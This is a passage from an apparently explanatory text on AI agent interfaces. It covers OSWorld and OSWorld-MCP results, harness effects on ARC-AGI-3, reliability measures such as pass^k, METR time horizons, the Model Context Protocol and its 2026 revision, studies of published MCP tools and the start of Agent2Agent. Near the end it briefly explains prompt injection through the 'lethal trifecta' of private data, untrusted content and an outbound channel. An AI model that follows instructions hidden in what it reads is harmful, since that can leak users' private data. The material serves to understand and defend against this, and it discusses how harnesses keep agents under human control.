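*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a stopgap. It proposes redesigning software so that machines can call it directly, instead of adapting agents to software made for people. That may be better for new programs, but much existing software will keep its menus and buttons for years.

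### A screen, a mouse and a keyboard

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks built around such software, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail program and the GIMP image editor. About a quarter of the tasks involve more than one application. Thirty are impossible, for example because they require a feature the program no longer has, and the correct response is to declare failure.

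Every task runs in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, so a mistake can't damage the computer it runs on. The researchers can restore the virtual machine from a saved snapshot, so each attempt starts from the same state. Many tasks start partway through, with files already open and windows arranged. When the agent stops, a script inspects the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's stored cookies and checks that Amazon's are gone. Zhu and Cai call for this kind of verification.

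At each step the harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a line of code such as `click(300, 540)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`. The harness carries out the action and takes another picture. Agents had 15 steps per task. Xie and colleagues also tried giving the models the accessibility tree, a structured text that lists the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen with their names and positions. The table shows the best result for each kind of input:

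| Input | Best model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.80 |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, plus text | GPT-4V | 11.77 |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | GPT-4V | 12.17 |
| Accessibility tree alone | GPT-4 | 12.24 |
| People | – | 72.36 |

The people were computer science students who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They typically needed just under two minutes per task.

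The best agent, GPT-4, worked from the accessibility tree, a text description of what is on the screen, instead of a screenshot. It could copy a button's position from the text, while models that worked from screenshots had to estimate the position and often clicked in the wrong place. They also repeated actions and coped badly with unexpected windows. Xie and colleagues still considered screenshots alone the right approach in the long run, because some programs supply no usable accessibility tree and others can produce one that is tens of thousands of tokens long.

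Models have since become far better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes per task. The students scored 72.36 per cent on the original version, so the similarity to Astra's score is a coincidence and does not show that the model now matches people.

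### What the harness can check

The choice between commands and a screen also affects how much control the principal has. Suppose the shop manager lets the agent issue refunds. With a tool for the purpose, the model generates a call like this:

```
{"tool": "refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 12.50}}
```

On the screen, the same refund might be:

```
click(812, 446)
```

The harness can parse the first request, so it can confirm that the order exists, refuse any amount over £50, ask the manager to approve the rest, and keep a log that an accountant could follow. The second request gives only a position to click, and its effect depends on what is there when the click arrives, which could be "Refund", "Refund all" or a pop-up that opened after the last screenshot. To enforce the £50 limit, the harness would have to interpret the screenshot.

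A screen also leaves out much of the state behind it. A spreadsheet window may show 40 rows of a 4,000-row table, and a page that looks finished may still be processing a payment. Text interfaces can also hide state, as when a shell command produces no output. SWE-agent's harness removed that source of doubt by sending the model a message that the command had run successfully.

A screen lets an agent use almost any program that a person can use, without anyone having to write a tool first. It also gives the agent many more possible actions. An agent with only a refund tool can only issue refunds, but one with a screen can press any button available to the account it is logged in to. The screen also shows the agent text from strangers, some of which may be written to mislead it.

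Typed commands are easy to check only when they are narrow. SWE-agent kept access to the ordinary Linux commands, so its model could write a program and then run it with a line such as `python fix.py`. The harness can't determine from that line what the program does. This makes shell commands harder to check than calls to a refund tool, and more like actions on a screen.

Many jobs need both commands and a screen. A programmer who fixes a web page edits the code and then looks at the page. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine coding with screen use, and checks the resulting software with automatic tests.

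### The same models with and without tools

SWE-agent and OSWorld used different tasks, so their scores can't show which connection works better. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) made a direct comparison by running the same models twice on 361 of the OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with the screen plus 158 tools. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. In the second run, the agent could choose between a tool and a mouse or keyboard action at every step. For example, installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four actions on the screen or one tool call.

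The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Screen, 15 steps | Screen and tools, 15 steps | Screen, 50 steps | Screen and tools, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
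| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Tools helped every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were the weakest at controlling the screen, gained the most, at 12 to 14 points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained three to five. However, Qwen2.5-VL was nearly as weak as o3 on the screen but gained less than a point at 50 steps, and it took more steps on average once it had tools. Even with tools, o3 scored lower than Claude 4 Sonnet did with the screen alone.

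o3 gained most on the 250 tasks that reviewers had identified as ones a tool could make more efficient, as one would expect if the tools caused the gains. Its score at 15 steps rose from 8.5 to 25.4 per cent on these tasks, compared with a rise from 7.8 to 9.1 per cent on the other 111. But the test probably overstates the benefit of tools somewhat, because 72 of the 264 candidate tools from which Jia and colleagues chose began as code that o3 wrote to solve these same tasks. Although the reviewers rejected tools that fitted only one task, a business that connects an agent to its own software is unlikely to start with tools so well matched to its work.

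Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate", the share of tasks in which the agent both solved the task and made the expected choice, which was to use a tool where one would help and to avoid tools elsewhere. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a rate of 36.3 per cent, and they conclude that models use tools too little. But the rate is low partly because the model solved only 43.3 per cent of the tasks. It made the expected choice in about 84 per cent of the tasks it solved (36.3 ÷ 43.3).

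More tools can also make an agent worse. The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 at once, its score fell from 20.5 to 15.5 per cent, which they attribute to the length of the tool descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions raised the score to 22.7 per cent. Combining tools was also difficult. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet solved none with the screen alone and 16.7 per cent with tools.

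### A stronger model still depends on its harness

A test from autumn 2026 suggests that such details don't become less important as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, compares two harnesses running the same model.

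The standard harness is deliberately minimal and works the same way for every company's models. It carries over only the model's own notes from one request to the next. The "provider adapter" instead uses the memory features built by the model's developer, preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
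|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, and the runs were cheaper. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it. Without the adapter, the model lost its reasoning and had to either reconstruct it or continue without it. At low effort, it mostly didn't reconstruct it.

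OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, narrowed the gap. It reached 100 per cent only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The adapter accounts for the difference between 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, because nothing else changed. But it contains no solutions to the games, and the reasoning it preserves came from the model, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in giving the harness the credit. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapted score is closer to what a customer using the developer's own software would get.

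SWE-agent solved fewer tasks when it kept its full history, most of which was old file contents and command output. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning and condenses the rest.

### Reliability over many steps

The scores so far are averages over tasks. For someone who depends on an agent, it also matters how well the agent holds up over a long task and whether it succeeds again on the next attempt. For n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a run without errors is:

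P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and its chance of getting that far without a failure drops below 50 per cent at step 69. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but an agent can repair some of its errors. Let r be the share that it repairs. Only the remaining errors are fatal, so the chance of success becomes:

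P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent, as it would if it made a tenth as many errors. This helps explain why training that mainly improves recovery, as Zhu and colleagues found in their small model, can raise success over whole runs so much.

Steps are not independent either, and one failure often makes another more likely. In SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2 per cent after a single failed edit. Just over half of all runs included at least one failed edit, and chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4 per cent of the failed runs that Yang and colleagues classified. A failed edit may confuse the model, or it may only be a sign that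 the file is hard to edit, but in either case the formula fails because it assumes that steps are independent.

Repeating a task is a more direct way to measure reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent has tools for using the shop's or airline's database and a written policy it must follow. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The request, the policy and the starting database are the same in every run, but the customer's wording and the agent's replies vary.

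Software researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several versions and keep the one that works. A customer gets one attempt, and a shop needs the agent to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the two estimates for that task are:

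pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the benchmark averages the results over all its tasks. If an agent succeeds in six attempts out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeeded in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent. Both failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 per cent.

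The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2 per cent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent. If every task had the same 61.2 per cent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2 per cent of them (0.612⁸ ≈ 0.02). The actual figure was much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

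Consistency matters to whoever deploys the agent. Suppose two agents both average 50 per cent. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^8 is 50 per cent and its owner can learn which requests to send to a person. The other has an even chance of solving each task, so its pass^8 is 0.4 per cent and it may fail on any request.

τ-bench also includes failures from which an agent can't recover. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must first list every item to be exchanged. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the GPT-4o agent exchanged the first straight away. It then had no permitted way to exchange the second, even if it understood its mistake, so r in the formula above is zero for such a step.

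Newer models are better but still inconsistent. On *E-Bench* (2026), which requires exact changes to the state of real products and gives no partial credit, the top model in July, Kimi-K3, solved 87.62 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts but 58.82 per cent all three times. GPT-5.5 solved 82.97 and 57.59 per cent, respectively.

Pass^k is measured in favourable conditions, because it repeats the same request with working tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies the conditions and deliberately introduces faults. A shop would face both on an ordinary day, when customers phrase things oddly and the courier's system goes down. A pass on τ-bench also doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. An agent that returns the right item without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but the run counts as a success because the database ends up correct.

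### How long a task agents can finish

Percentage scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability as a length of time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent.

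*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The 27 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may take much more or much less. The model also fails tasks of this length half the time. If it failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, as in the simple formula, its horizon would be just under 9 hours at 80 per cent reliability (27 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 8.7) and about 24 minutes at 99 per cent. Real horizons depend on how well the model recovers from mistakes and may not follow this curve, but a horizon at 50 per cent is a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised.

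The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and for some tasks it has only an estimate because nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the normal variation between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the rate of improvement is much better established than the length of the horizons.

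A larger omission is work that a program can't check, though METR has begun to include some. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In reinforcement learning, developers can readily reward code that passes its tests but have no comparable way to reward choosing a good research question.

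OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These figures are averages across very different kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed in 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

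This measure is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but it is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate rises as they learn which jobs suit an agent and falls as they try more ambitious ones, even if the agent stays the same. The rate also excludes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a person, although the agent may still have saved that person most of an afternoon. It also omits the cost, which Udinmwen puts at up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

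A horizon of 27 hours seems hard to reconcile with a success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

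The comparison is a strong argument against reading 27 hours as the length of any job an agent can take over. It is a weaker argument that METR measured wrongly, because a task with a checkable answer has to state what counts as finished, and a colleague's request often leaves that for someone to decide. People at OpenAI still make such decisions. The company's earlier *Research acceleration* post, from September, describes them as setting priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of agent use and success.

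## The Model Context Protocol: connecting one model to many outside systems

A call to a refund tool gives the harness more information to check than a click on a screen does, but a developer has to write the tool first. Until late 2024, developers usually had to write a new version for each AI application, because each company described and called tools in its own way. Connecting 10 applications to 100 services could take up to 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol, each application and each service implements the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations. The actual reduction in work is smaller, since few applications need every service and someone still has to set up an account and permissions for each connection.

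The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Jia and colleagues used for the 158 tools in their test, is a standard of this kind. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. OpenAI, a competitor, adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Competitors that use MCP therefore no longer rely on Anthropic to maintain it.

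By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP connections. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated systems often download the same library again each time they build a program. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. At Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, agents now make nearly 20 per cent of all interactive queries.

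### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a coding tool or the shop manager's email agent, and it acts as the harness. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the manager's computer or on another company's machines. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with one server. If the email agent connects to the shop's order system and to the courier, its host runs two clients.

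In the earlier parcel example, someone at the shop had to write `track_parcel`. With MCP, the courier can publish one server, and any merchant whose AI application supports the standard can connect to it.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Resources are data that the host can add to the model's context, such as the shop's returns policy. Prompts are reusable templates, such as standard instructions for answering a complaint about a late parcel. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables and a prompt with sample queries.

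MCP covers the exchange between clients and servers, not how the host uses the model or manages its context. The host's developer still decides which tools the model sees, how many steps it may take and when a person has to approve a call. Two applications connected to the same server can therefore give their users very different amounts of control.

### Finding and calling a tool

The messages below are simplified and leave out some required fields. The client starts by requesting a list of the courier's tools:

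```
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server replies with a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts:

```
{"id": 1, "result": {
  "tools": [{
    "name": "track_parcel",
    "description": "Get the latest status for a parcel",
    "inputSchema": {"tracking_number": "string"}}],
  "ttlMs": 300000}}
```

The last field tells the client that it can reuse this list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The host collects lists from its other servers in the same way and puts the combined list into the model's input. The model then generates the name of a tool and its arguments, as it did before. The host looks up which server offers that tool, and the client for that server sends the call:

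```
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "arguments": {"tracking_number": "603518274"},
  "_meta": {"protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
```

The server looks up the parcel and returns the result:

```
{"id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Held at depot. Expected 8 December."}]}}
```

The matching `id` shows which request the result answers, and the loop then continues.

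The list of tools can change while the agent is in use. Suppose the courier adds a tool called `redirect_parcel`. The courier's server can notify every client that has requested such notices, and a client typically responds by fetching the new list. The agent may then be able to send parcels to new addresses, even though nobody at the shop has changed a setting. The manager determined the agent's action space when the shop wrote its own tools, but a courier running an outside server can also expand it, unless the host withholds new tools until the manager approves them.

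### The revision of July 2026

The fifth version of MCP, published on 28 July 2026, changed the standard more than any version since the first. Much of the change concerns sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with a remote server, received a session number and attached it to every later request. A large service runs many copies of its server and uses a load balancer to distribute requests among them. Sessions made this difficult because each client had to keep reaching the copy that had opened its session, and operators had to maintain a store of sessions for all the copies.

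The new version has no sessions. Every request carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, so any copy of the server can handle it without remembering earlier requests. Engineers call such a protocol stateless. A request to a remote server now also names its tool in a header, outside the main message, so a company's network gateway can limit or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message. Servers must reject a request if the header and the message disagree, which prevents a caller from labelling a refund as a search.

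Many jobs still require a server to keep track of something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server can now return a handle, which is a short identifier:

```
{"basket_id": "bkt_123"}
```

The model includes this handle in its next call, for example to a tool that adds an item. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain in their post on the release candidate that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle, combine it with others and pass it from one step to the next. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, adds that visible handles make an agent's work easier to log. But Jones warns that a handle that gives unlimited power to whoever holds it only moves the risk. Servers need to restrict what each handle permits, check it on every call and make it expire. They also need to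 check whose basket it is, because a model can miscopy a handle.

The revision also changes how a server asks the user a question in the middle of a call. Suppose the model requests a refund and the shop's server needs confirmation. It returns an unfinished result:

```
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"confirm": {
   "message": "Refund £12.50 for order 4417?"}},
 "requestState": "..."}
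```

The host shows the question to the manager. The client then resends the original call with the manager's answer and the `requestState` text, which contains whatever the server needs to resume. Servers may ask such questions only while processing a client's request, so a prompt can always be traced to something the user or the agent started. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature to confirm queries that would delete data.

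These questions let a service build confirmation into its own tools instead of relying on every AI application to add it. The safeguard is only partial, because it depends on the server's developers to decide which calls need confirmation and on the host to put the question to a person.

MCP now has an optional extension called Tasks for calls that take minutes or hours, which works only if both the client and the server support it. The server replies to a call with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress, supply more information or cancel the task. An earlier version also let clients request a list of tasks. The maintainers removed that request because, without sessions, a server could not safely determine which tasks a client was entitled to see.

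The new authorization rules address a problem with connecting one application to many services. MCP recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without revealing the password. The user logs in through an authorization server, which issues a temporary code, and the client exchanges the code for credentials. A host with 20 connections may deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that a client must check the issuer's identity whenever the response includes it, and must never use credentials from one authorization server with another.

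These changes make large services easier to run, but SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, each server's developer now has to design and protect handles. Servers that follow only the new version also may not work with older clients. To make later changes less disruptive, the maintainers now promise at least 12 months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it.

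### The cost of many connections

Adding a server takes little effort, but every server can use up part of the model's context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Suppose a host connects to 20 servers with 15 tools each, and each tool's description takes 150 tokens. The descriptions occupy 45,000 tokens before the customer's message arrives. The results of calls also take up space. Jia and colleagues found that too many descriptions can also make an agent less successful.

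*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP leaves open how much of the tool descriptions and results the model must see, but that existing applications usually put everything into its context. The paper compares this with an alternative that Anthropic and Cloudflare have introduced, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools.

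Suppose the manager wants to know which of the 400 parcels sent on 2 December will arrive late. With ordinary calls, the model requests the status of each parcel, and all 400 results enter its context. Alternatively, it can write something like this:

```
late = []
for order in find_orders(shipped="2 December"):
    status = track_parcel(order.tracking_number)
    if status.expected_delivery > order.promised_date:
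        late.append(order.order_id)
print(late)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The 400 results stay there, and the model receives only the list of late orders.

Felendler and colleagues compared the two approaches on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of tasks for agents that use real MCP servers. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. The ten servers included Wikipedia, Reddit, a unit converter and a weather service. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted every task with both approaches. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers averaged their scores.

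With all three models, writing code used fewer tokens and took less time on average, and the token savings grew with the number of servers. Ordinary calls often took dozens of turns, while most code-based attempts took one, partly because a program counted as a single turn however many tools it called. This counting rule doesn't affect the token counts or times. But code also produced more unusually slow runs, mainly when the agent had to search through many servers for suitable tools.

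Quality was similar in most settings, but code did worse on some tasks with three servers. There, the model typically planned the whole job incorrectly, for example by leaving out a condition. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice an unexpected result and change its plan. Felendler and colleagues found that ordinary calls suited work where each step depends on reading the result of the last, such as judging which search results were relevant. Code was better suited to calculations and to repeating the same operation on many items, like the search for late parcels.

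The experiment is small, especially for tasks with three servers, and all three models are now old. It also changed both how the agent called tools and how it loaded their descriptions. The code-writing agent loaded only the descriptions it needed, after it had received the task, while the ordinary agent started with all of them. Some of the savings may therefore come from loading fewer descriptions, which a host could also do with ordinary calls. The latest MCP documentation recommends this for applications that connect to many servers.

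Code is also harder to supervise. A host can show the manager a proposed refund and wait for approval, but a program may contain a loop that issues 400 refunds. The host can still check each call as the program makes it, if its developer has built in that check. Felendler and colleagues found that a sandbox alone was not enough, because a program could do damage with the tools it was allowed to use. They conclude that code execution needs stronger controls than ordinary calls and should not simply replace those calls.

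### What the published tools do

Many developers publish their MCP servers, so researchers can study what agents can do without needing any company's private records. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a real server rather than, for example, documentation. Stein kept only servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388.

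The same model then sorted the tools into three categories. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse information or help with planning. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. To check the results, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

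For a measure of popularity, Stein used monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. These counts were available for 3,854 of the servers. Over the whole period, the most common kind of tool was not the most downloaded:

| Category | Share of published tools (%) | Share of downloads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning | 13.4 | 3.3 |
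| Action | 36.0 | 64.8 |

Action tools rose from 27 per cent of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Classification errors are unlikely to explain a change this large, unless the model's errors also changed greatly over time. Most of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Developers have therefore used MCP largely to give agents the kind of broad access that OSWorld tested, although it can also limit an agent to a few narrow functions.

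Stein estimates that general-purpose tools of this kind grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, but this is less certain than the rise in action tools. Six experts checked the model's judgements about which servers were general-purpose and agreed only 72 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.7 for the three categories.

Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Even in occupations where mistakes can be serious, the tools tended to handle less critical tasks. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorize prescriptions. Finance had more high-stakes action tools than this pattern would predict. The number of public servers that could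 make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

AI systems are also helping to build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for about 69 per cent of the AI-assisted servers. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its project's first month contained at least one visible trace, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes or a settings file for such an agent. This method misses unlabelled help, so the true share is probably higher. It also doesn't measure how much of a server the AI wrote. More frequent labelling of AI contributions could account for some of the increase.

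The study's main limitation is that downloads are an imperfect measure of use. If a coding agent installs a server on a new virtual machine every morning, each installation may count as a download, even if the agent never calls the server. A person who uses a ready-made connection in Claude or ChatGPT every day may add nothing to the count. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what businesses rely on. Smithery's usage records, which include servers that run remotely, support this concern, since computing tools made up 80 per cent of uses there, compared with 90 per cent of downloads.

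Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool it contains, which adds another distortion. If a browser server has 20 tools that act and 5 that read, a single download adds 20 to the total for action and 5 to the total for perception, even if the developer only wanted to read web pages. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install software that lets agents act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents do so.

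### How far deployed agents go on their own

Unlike download counts, interviews and surveys can show how organisations use their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Its main results come from the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68 per cent said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said fewer than five.

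The interviews suggest that teams set these limits deliberately, accepting less capable agents in return for more control over them. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the main stages of the work in advance. One healthcare agent checked a patient's insurance coverage first, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and finally identified risks. It worked independently within each stage but could not change the order. Another agent, which helped engineers investigate faults, could write a report but not alter the running system.

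This need not conflict with the popularity of action tools, because the two studies measured different properties. Stein's categories describe the actions available to an agent, whereas a limit on steps restricts its autonomy. The samples also differ, since Stein's data could include anyone who downloaded a server, even hobbyists, while Pan and colleagues drew on professional networks and events for people who build agents, and focused on systems with real users.

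The survey ran from July to October 2025, so its figures may be out of date. Models can now complete much longer tasks, and organisations may have relaxed their limits in response. A ten-step limit also restricts an agent less when it writes code, because one step can be a program that calls a tool 400 times.

### What a valid call leaves open

A correctly formatted MCP call does not show that the server is trustworthy. The server's operator writes the tool descriptions that the model relies on, and could describe a tool inaccurately or change what it does after users have come to trust it. Servers with honest operators can also have security flaws. Felendler and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found eight classes of vulnerability, only three of which were familiar software bugs. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that MCP had spread faster than its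 security model developed.

Some risks come from using servers together, so checking them one at a time would not be enough. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) refer to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Together these can allow data theft, because a model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in what it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The email agent has all three once it can search the shop's orders, read customers' messages and send replies, even though each connection is reasonable by itself.

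A valid call also doesn't establish that the principal has authorized the action. OAuth credentials can show that an account holder gave an application permission to issue refunds, but not that the manager wanted this customer to receive this refund. The account holder may not have given that permission personally. With the enterprise system that Anthropic now supports, an administrator approves a connection once, and employees get access automatically when they first log in. This saves a large company a lot of work, but it also means that an employee's agent can gain new abilities that the employee didn't choose.

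Hosts could fill this gap by asking the user before each consequential call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. Both recommendations use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards means that something is recommended but not required. The specification also does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an application can comply with MCP even if it never asks the user before issuing a refund.

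Finally, a result marked `complete` shows only that the server finished processing the request. If the model's call specifies the wrong customer's order, a reliable server will return an accurate record of that order. The server can't detect the mistake because it receives the call but not the manager's request.

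## Agent2Agent and teams of agents: what changes when agents work with each other

When the shop's email agent calls `track_parcel`, the courier's server performs one known operation and returns the result. The shop's model then decides what to do next. Suppose the courier also runs an agent, and the shop's agent asks it to find out why a parcel is stuck and get it delivered. The courier's agent decides the steps, and the shop doesn't see them. It might search several databases, contact the depot or pass part of the job to a third agent.

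Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for handing over work in this way. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "opaque execution", which means that agents rely on what they declare and send to each other, and don't need to share their plans, reasoning or tools. The courier can therefore let outsiders use its agent without exposing its own systems, and can replace the model behind the agent without telling them. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) contrasts this with MCP, which standardises how an agent uses a tool. The two differ in which side plans the work. Both can handle long jobs, since MCP's Tasks extension covers calls that take hours.

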